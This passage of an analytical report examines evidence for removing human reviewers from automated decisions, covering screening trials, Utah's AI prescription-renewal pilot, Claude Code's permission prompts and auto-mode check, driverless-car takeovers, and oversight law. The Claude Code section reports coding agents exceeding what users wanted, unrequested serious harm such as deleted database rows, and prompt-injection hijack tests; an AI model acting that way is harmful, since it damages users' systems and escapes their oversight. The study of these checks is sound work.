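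The difference in detection had a *p*-value below 0.001, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had compared two separate groups of this size. They probably applied both methods to the same women, as in ScreenTrustCAD. If so, radiologists still read the low-risk mammograms as part of the standard method, and the study shows what effect partial removal would have had, without having exposed the women to its full risk.

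Even though detection rose, the AI may have missed some cancers among the mammograms it cleared. Radiologists with AI support may have found enough extra cancers among the remaining women to outweigh those misses. Detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with ordinary mammograms, but detection and recalls stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays.

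Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports on a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored tomosynthesis examinations, in which sorting by AI score could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening finds 600 cancers among 100,000 women, the AI sorting would miss about 16 of them. An AI might also find cancers that the radiologists had overlooked, but only follow-up or further tests could confirm them.

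### Chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease

Some systems are designed from the start to work without a human reader. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormality. Radiologists still report the rest.

In Denmark, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested a different commercial system on stored chest X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It detected 99.1% of the abnormal images and could have cleared 28% of the normal ones without a radiologist. But most of the images were abnormal, so the cleared normal images made up less than 8% of the total. The system would have cleared about 130 images, of which about ten were abnormal. This means that nearly 8% of the images no radiologist would see were abnormal, which is much less reassuring than 99.1% sensitivity, although many of the abnormalities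 in such images may be minor. In a population with fewer abnormal images, the same system would clear a larger share of images, and a smaller share of those would be abnormal.

Diabetic eye screening goes further, with AI reading nearly every image. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, often before symptoms appear. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye and decides whether to refer the person to a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images. In the supporting trial of 900 people at primary-care clinics, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The photographs were good enough for the software to analyse in about 96% of cases.

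The trial compared the system with fixed performance targets, using expert readings of more detailed images as the correct answers. It didn't compare patients' outcomes with and without a human reader. The value of removing a reader depends on what care patients would otherwise receive. A system that misses 13% of cases might be unacceptable in a clinic where specialists already examine every patient, but it could be a large improvement where many people with diabetes have no eye examination.

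*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening* and *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* both use stored images to test replacing one of two human readers with AI.

### One version, one threshold, one population

MASAI used version 1.7 of an AI called Transpara. The final results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and by then a newer version was available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the shares were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version might therefore improve detection in MASAI's process without reducing interval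 cancers, the outcome that the trial took years to measure.

The threshold can matter as much as the software version. Dembrower and colleagues set their threshold on old images to give a 2% increase in detection, but the actual increase was 6%. They suggest that hospitals may need to recalibrate the threshold repeatedly during use. When researchers ran Google's system in the background at 12 British sites, the scores were distributed differently from those for the stored mammograms, and the system needed a new threshold. Without a new threshold, the same software can flag more or fewer women.

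Trials can also exclude the people for whom removing a reader is riskiest. ScreenTrustCAD left out 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the AI for them. MASAI included women with implants, but it used one brand of X-ray machine, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single unit read the images. A hospital with less experienced staff can't assume that one of its readers will do as well alone. MASAI's AI also failed to score 368 examinations, which radiologists read in the standard way. A programme that dismissed its second readers would need someone to handle such cases.

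Most of these trials removed one of two readers. In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. Many organisations that propose removing a checkpoint have only one reviewer per case. For them, the closest evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD's AI-alone calculation and the Spanish study, where people would still have examined the suspicious cases. Under that arrangement, people could catch the AI's false alarms but not the cases it wrongly clears, so an organisation that adopts it would still need to check a sample of the cleared cases.

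## Three staged removals: prescriptions, coding agents and driverless cars

Breast-screening researchers could test removing a reader before programmes relied on the change. Most organisations have no such trial, so they remove human reviewers in stages and give the machine more freedom as its record grows. Public documents describe in some detail the staged removal of physicians who check prescription renewals in Utah, programmers who approve a coding agent's commands, and safety drivers in automated cars.

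### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic, a US health company, built an AI system that renews prescriptions for medicines a patient already takes. The patient proves their identity, photographs the bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software compares the answers with dispensing records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

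Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals. The state agreed not to enforce some of those rules against Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out how physicians will withdraw:

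| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists benchmarks for moving through these phases, including the share of requests the AI approves and its "concordance" with physicians, but it sets no minimum for concordance. The state can therefore set the standard after seeing the results, which gives it flexibility but removes the protection of a margin fixed in advance. The agreement does require Doctronic to report concordance separately for approvals and denials.

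Phase one is also small for such a varied workload. Even if all 250 renewals were verified and had no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2%, as calculated earlier. The 250 patients average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs, so a rarely prescribed drug could reach phase two without being tested.

Other accounts describe a different plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on Politico's reporting, says physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so this plan would require at least 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic says it will check 10% of cases in phase two. The agreement requires a check of every case in that phase, and a 10% sample would miss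 most individual errors.

### The first five months of renewals

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports the main figures:

| AI's decision | Share of requests | Physicians' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | First physician agreed in 91% of cases; first or second physician agreed in 97% |
| Do not renew automatically | 28% | Appropriate in 69% of escalations; too cautious in 31% |

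If the 69% applies to all requests the AI declined to renew, physicians and the AI agreed on about 85% of requests overall, with a kappa of about 0.61. The 72% of requests that the AI would have renewed matter most for removing review, because the others still go to a physician. At the same rates, 1,000 requests in phase two would produce about 720 automatic renewals, and a physician would later question about 65 of them. Since each renewal supplies at least 30 days of medicine, a review soon after issue could still prevent some harm, but not a dangerous reaction to the first few doses.

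The 97% figure is less informative than the 91%. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and asked for more information about, but nobody reviewed the ones the first had accepted, so the 97% has the upward bias of discrepant resolution. Suppose the second physician would also have questioned 9% of all the proposed renewals. Three of those nine percentage points came from renewals the first physician had also questioned, so the other six would come from renewals the first had accepted, and both physicians would have accepted only 85% of the total.

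On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other in 88% of cases, close to the 91% agreement between the first physician and the AI. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide summary for the medical board, likewise says that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging evidence that the AI follows ordinary practice.

The physicians' agreement with the AI is much weaker evidence that the renewals were safe. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed decisions the AI had already made, using information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent kidney problem, the physician could agree with its decision and both would be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but a dispensing record lacks, such as laboratory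 results, blood pressure readings, past allergic reactions and a specialist's decision to stop a drug. A better test would give a random sample of cases to outside physicians who have the full record and don't know what the AI decided. The state has started an independent evaluation, which its slides describe as a validation of the reported data. That would be useful, but it would not supply the missing medical facts.

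In its slides, the state calls the AI's overcaution a good sign, and for a pilot it probably is. But the 91% might not hold if the AI became less cautious. That figure covers only requests the current version approves, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The additional approvals would come from cases the AI now escalates, and physicians judged 69% of those escalations to be right. Doctronic would therefore need new evidence for those cases before physicians stopped reviewing them.

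About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement on a published scale, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Because physicians had to authorise every renewal, the lack of serious incidents can't show how safe the AI would be without them.

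### The company's study of 500 cases

Doctronic's application relied partly on an earlier study that compared the AI with clinicians across 500 urgent-care video or online consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of the cases where the two differed. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors.

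These figures imply that the AI and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis in about 95 cases but on the treatment in only four. That is possible because many minor illnesses need the same treatment, but it suggests that agreeing on treatment was a fairly easy test. The expert review covered only the mismatched diagnoses, so it couldn't find cases in which both made the same wrong diagnosis.

The task was also different, because an urgent-care clinician diagnoses a new complaint, while a physician renewing a heart medicine decides whether the patient should still be taking it. The pilot gives better evidence on renewals.

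### Objections from physicians

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after launch, and that every renewal is a chance to adjust doses, look for side effects and decide whether the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight, and objected to renewals that no physician reviews at the time.

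The board's argument concerns both errors and the purpose of the checkpoint. If physicians often renew prescriptions with little thought, high agreement between them and the AI could mean that both skip the reassessment. In its memorandum, the state concedes that conventional clinics often handle renewals in a queue with limited individual review, and argues that Doctronic therefore shouldn't face a stricter standard than existing services. That is a fair point about what patients would otherwise receive, but limited review also makes the physicians' approvals a weaker benchmark.

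The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that physicians still approved every renewal, that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The first reason is good for phase one but doesn't apply to the later phases, in which the AI will act before any physician reviews the renewal. Officials can cancel the pilot, but without a numerical benchmark nobody knows in advance when they would.

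The state did tighten the rules. The May memorandum recommended removing flecainide, a medicine for abnormal heart rhythms, from the eligible list, and the later slides confirm that one drug was removed. The memorandum also proposed extra questions about bleeding before the AI renews blood thinners, and physician visits for several higher-risk drugs. For all patients, it recommended encouraging access to their health records or a free consultation, while letting them decline both. It recommended removing a clause in Doctronic's terms that disclaimed liability for malpractice.

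Those changes came from clinicians who examined the drug list and asked what could go wrong. Agreement rates would probably not have revealed the problem with flecainide, since few of the first patients would have been taking it. The experts who reviewed the list before launch had left the drug on it, so one expert review was not enough either.

Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that physicians were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

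### Numerical standards in Utah's later pilots

Utah has since used the same staged approach elsewhere. Physicians also review the first 250 requests in a renewal service from Legion Health, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported three more pilots in October, covering prescription renewals, acne treatment and postpartum physical therapy.

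Nolla Health's acne pilot has a numerical standard, unlike Doctronic's agreement. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that two physicians will review every prescription at first. To move to the next phase, the AI must reach at least 95% concordance and miss no "hard stops", cases it must send to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. In the final phase, physicians will still review at least 10% of cases.

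If Utah applied the 95% rule to Doctronic's results, the AI would fail on the first physician's judgment (91%) and pass after the second look (97%). A threshold set in advance is therefore useful only if the agreement also specifies how to count disagreements. The rule on hard stops has a similar weakness, because a system can easily miss none if few patients should trigger one. After 20 hard stops without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The company could estimate that rate more precisely by submitting several hundred invented cases that should trigger a hard stop.

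### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic removed a checkpoint that its users had largely stopped using. In March 2026, the company reported that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people click without reading. Users of the same product reject plans more often, which gives this some support. But they may reject a plan because they want a different feature, while a routine command gives them little reason to object. Anthropic also acknowledges that most prompts probably concerned safe commands. The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% is as ambiguous as any other fall in overrides, and the people who still saw prompts may have been a different group.

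Users' settings are better evidence that the checkpoint was already disappearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and some of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Those sessions had no human review to replace, so an automated check would add protection.

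Anthropic had first offered auto mode as an option in March. In a test it published then, the check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a false-alarm rate that the later study of 1,053 testers lacked.

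At these two rates, if one action in 1,000 overreaches, the check would stop 83 of the 100 harmful actions in every 100,000 and interrupt about 400 harmless ones. Someone who approved every action by hand would face 100,000 prompts. False alarms also cause fairly little disruption here, because the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. The estimate depends heavily on the error rate, which Anthropic has not measured for all actions.

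A log of the check's decisions is as hard to interpret as a log of human decisions. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. But at the March false-alarm rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block, so all of the blocks at Gusto could be false alarms.

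### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

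These are percentages of flagged sessions, and a comparison of safety needs the percentage of all sessions. A made-up example shows how the two can point in opposite directions:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Auto mode would have the lower rate among flagged sessions but the higher rate overall if the safety systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as the other mode's. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates for the two modes.

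Users also chose their own mode. Careful programmers may have preferred auto mode to skipping the checks, or people may have used it for less dangerous work. But auto mode encourages longer sessions, which give the agent more chances to do damage, so auto mode might look better in a comparison per action. The model that graded the commands may also have misjudged whether users wanted the ones they approved but never explicitly asked for. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but doesn't establish it by itself.

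Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested a narrower danger, that instructions hidden in material the agent read could hijack it. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts, so the test mainly shows how resistant the models were and very little about what the check added.

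### The change of default

Anthropic announced on 7 August that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, starting a week later. Enterprise customers kept manual approval as the default at first. An October update extended the auto mode default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

That extension goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic says the data in its announcement are about Claude Code, where an action is usually a command or a file change. In another app, the agent might send an email or edit a shared document, and a check tested on programming commands may miss errors and raise false alarms at different rates there.

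Users can return to manual approval at any time, and administrators can require it for a whole organisation. Claude Code also returns to it automatically if the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This protects against an agent that keeps trying actions that the check classifies as dangerous, but not against actions that the check wrongly allows, because only blocked actions count towards those limits.

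The separate advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand covers some of those cases. But a person who reviews only the few important changes has to recognise them, and auto mode doesn't select them. An organisation can make the advice more reliable by using its settings to require approval for certain systems.

### Takeovers as an override log

Automated cars have a longer record of staged removal. During testing, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. For about a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report these "disengagements" every year. Companies had to report each time the automated mode failed or the driver had to take control for safety, along with the total distance driven.

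The result is an override log in which miles take the place of reviews. Like other logs, it leaves out missed errors and doesn't show whether a takeover prevented a crash. Still, journalists and companies used the average distance between takeovers to rank developers. The figures for Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, show why that was a mistake:

| Reporting year | Waymo: miles per takeover | Cruise: miles per takeover |
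|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 30,000 | About 28,500 |
| 2021 | About 8,000 | About 42,000 |
| 2022 | About 17,000 | About 96,000 |

Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters in 2021, when it expanded its testing in San Francisco. Busy city streets produce more difficult situations than quiet suburban roads, so the same software can have a much worse figure there. In March 2022, Waymo began carrying employees in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Under a rule based on this log, it would have had to keep its drivers just as it was preparing to remove them.

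Cruise's cars drove farther between takeovers than Waymo's in both later years. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. One crash can't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's on average. But the long distance between takeovers hadn't indicated how the car would behave after such a collision.

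Companies could also influence the count by deciding which takeovers were necessary for safety and how early drivers should intervene. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more takeovers and probably have fewer crashes. If the public treats each takeover as a failure, the company has an incentive to make drivers wait longer before taking over. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, criticised the measure in his 2020 essay *The Disengagement Myth*. In 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the reports with more specific ones on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking.

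### What replaced takeover counts

Waymo simulated what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over, to learn which takeovers mattered. In a 2020 paper, Schwall and colleagues at Waymo covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix and 65,000 miles without them. They counted 47 collisions or minor contacts, of which 18 actually happened and 29 occurred only in simulation.

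This comes close to measuring the value of the checkpoint directly. The drivers prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles, and most would have been minor. The method depends on predicting how other people would have reacted, which is easier when a car brakes late than at a crowded junction. Prediction is also easier for driving than for most office decisions, although a company could sometimes run an AI's rejected action in a copy of its systems.

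Waymo also used simulation to study rare disasters. Its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can test dangers that would never come up in a short trial, but only those that someone already knows about.

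Most of the statistical evidence from the road came after the safety drivers were gone. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, it had reported only 65,000 miles without a driver. Waymo's researchers later used a human benchmark of about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, which works out to about 0.2 crashes over that distance. Having no injury crashes would therefore be almost no evidence about injury risk. Waymo based its decision on simulation, closed-track tests and millions of miles with safety drivers.

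Waymo then increased its driverless mileage gradually, and the later results were much stronger. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, where human drivers would be expected to have about 26. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction was probably more than 70%. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo later compared 56.7 million miles with human crash rates and found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. These results should be read with some caution because Waymo was involved in both studies and it is difficult to match human driving to the same roads, but police reports and insurance claims are harder to influence than takeover counts.

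Comparing death rates requires far more driving. Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

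Good averages can also hide a particular kind of error. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled its software to correct the problem, and the district reported further violations after an update. A low overall crash rate gave no reason to expect these violations, but a safety driver would probably have prevented many of them.

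Waymo's driverless cars can still request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that responses slowed, and some cars blocked the streets. A small team can handle occasional requests from many machines, but one fault or outage can trigger requests from all of them at once.

Other developers have taken different approaches. Aurora, which develops automated trucks, assembled a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence for each claim, before it started driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Tesla began its taxi service in Austin that year with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 began offering some rides without one.

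### The three removals compared

| | Utah renewals | Claude Code | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Physicians' agreement with the AI | Dangerous commands blocked and harm in flagged sessions | Simulated collisions, then crashes and insurance claims |
| Who judged | The company's physicians, with an outside evaluation under way | The company, a research vendor and outside testers | Company researchers, an insurer and regulators |
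| Decision | Keep full review in phase one, with later phases planned | Replace most prompts with an automated check | Remove the driver in chosen areas and keep remote help |
| What could reverse it | The state or the company ends the agreement | Repeated blocks, or a change of settings | A suspended permit, a recall or the company's own decision |

Anthropic and Waymo both used evidence beyond the override log. For Claude Code, Anthropic tested the reviewer and its replacement on the same known errors, and Waymo estimated what the safety driver had prevented. Doctronic's pilot still relies mainly on agreement between physicians and the AI, but the 9% of renewals that its physicians questioned would be a good place to start a similar study. Outside experts with full medical records could establish how many of those patients the AI's decision would have harmed.

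The three also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Programmers can often restore a deleted file from a backup, so Anthropic can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a car. Prescription renewals fall between the two. A physician can cancel most of them the next day, but by then a patient on a blood thinner may already be bleeding.

Crashes are easier to use as evidence because other drivers, police and insurers usually learn of them. The harm from a wrong renewal may appear months later as a fall or kidney damage, and nobody may connect it with the AI. Doctronic must report harmful outcomes it learns of, but its agreement sets up no systematic way to find them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) notes that the original prescriber may not even know that Doctronic renewed the medicine. Before physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, Utah could follow Doctronic's patients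 through hospital and pharmacy records and compare them with similar patients who renewed through a clinic.

Restoring human review depends on information in the same way. Claude Code returns to manual approval automatically, but only in response to actions it has already blocked. A regulator can act on harm that the system missed if someone reports it fully. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it said the company had misrepresented safety information, including by not initially showing officials the part of the video where the car dragged the woman.

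## Where the law requires a human to stay

The law may prevent an organisation from removing a reviewer even when there is good evidence that the reviewer adds little. Doctronic's AI could work towards renewing prescriptions without human review only because Utah agreed not to enforce some licensing rules. European and British law also restrict decisions made without human review, but they seldom require a person to approve every decision. More often, they require that someone can supervise the system and step in, or that the people affected can ask a human to reconsider.

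### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit, education and border control. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

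- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Someone must have the power to change any decision, but Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to review every decision. A lender could let a system decide 10,000 applications while its staff monitor error rates, inspect samples and reverse decisions where necessary. Oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so supervising the system as a whole may not be enough if its decisions take effect immediately and nobody can undo them.

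The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An operator can't avoid this rule by showing that its software is almost always right. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, but only where they consider it disproportionate.

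Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions require a person to confirm every refusal, the deployer can't drop that step just because its own override log looks good. It would first have to persuade the provider to change the instructions.

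Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases reviewers handle and how quickly. Awareness is also a weak standard, because participants in some of the experiments described earlier missed many errors despite a warning.

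These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

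### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. None of these depends on accuracy, so a lender can't justify automatic refusals just by showing that its error rate is low. Under the contract or consent exception, the lender can stop reviewing every case, but it must still let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, so it needs people who can hear those challenges.

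A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, arguing that it supplied information and lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the agency would escape Article 22 because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

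The ruling concerned the agency that produced the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court did not hold that a lender's decision is automated whenever the loan officer is inattentive, but its reasoning makes it risky to rely on a person who merely follows the score.

The Court did not set an agreement rate above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. An override log alone couldn't establish whether a lender does, but a blind comparison could show how many low-scoring applicants the loan officers would still refuse without seeing the scores.

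### The UK's changed rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive rule that relies on safeguards.

A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may let an AI make most significant decisions alone if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rule is stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. These need the person's explicit consent. Without it, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary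 for a contract or required or authorised by law. The government can define meaningful involvement through regulations, with Parliament's approval.

The same Act sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This duty applies however accurate the AI is. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An official who could intervene but never does would therefore be enough to keep a decision outside that definition.

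The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) interprets the general rule in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, consider the data behind it, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

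If a company cuts human review from every case to one in ten, the other nine become solely automated decisions on the ICO's reading. The company needs the safeguards for such decisions in place on the day it makes the change, even if it has excellent evidence for making it. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

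Automated decisions by public bodies must also comply with equality and administrative law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, an organisation that works with London's councils. The report adds that the duty to explain how a decision was reached may discourage many organisations from using the new freedom.

### Override rates as evidence of meaningful involvement

The ICO treats a lack of overrides as a warning sign, but not as proof that reviewers are inattentive. Its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* describes tracking how often and why reviewers accept or reject the AI's output as a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance sets no minimum override rate. It predates the 2025 Act, but the Act's new definition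 follows the same idea.

An organisation that wants to remove its reviewers because they approve 99% of cases might argue that they approve without reading. It would then be admitting that its decisions may already be solely automated, perhaps without the safeguards the law requires. It should correct this problem even if it keeps the reviewers.

A healthy override rate can also mislead. The ICO studied employers that use software to score job applicants and found managers often concentrated on the high scorers. The case study in its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reads the applications marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

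In this made-up log of such a process, the manager appears to be reviewing actively:

| Software's recommendation | Candidates | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Reject | 700 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **60** | **6%** |

The 6% comes entirely from candidates the software favoured. The log doesn't prove that the manager neglected the other 700, who may all have been unsuitable. But if it also shows that the manager spent three seconds per rejection, the employer will have trouble demonstrating meaningful involvement. The employer must then either have someone properly assess every candidate or provide the safeguards.

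Testing reviewers gives better evidence. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, recommends manageable caseloads and a log of overrides with reasons. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. These exercises resemble seeded-error tests, although the toolkit doesn't specify a target catch rate.

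The older guidance also warns that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer has only the data that the AI used. The study of 62 bail judges gives this concern some support.

### Bank models in the United States

US banking supervisors, by contrast, have asked for evidence about the model rather than requiring a person at a fixed point. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told banks to analyse their overrides. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

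The new guidance describes validation as checking whether a model's design and assumptions are sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring whether it performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. Validation should be more rigorous for models that matter more to the bank. Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and have enough influence to get it changed. They examine the model as a whole, so a bank can follow the guidance without having an officer approve each loan.

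The new text has no equivalent of the 2011 passage on overrides. It does recommend comparing a model's outputs with outcomes to test expert judgment when the model's design relies heavily on that judgment. A bank could reasonably test its loan officers' judgment the same way, by tracking the outcomes of loans they approved against the model's advice.

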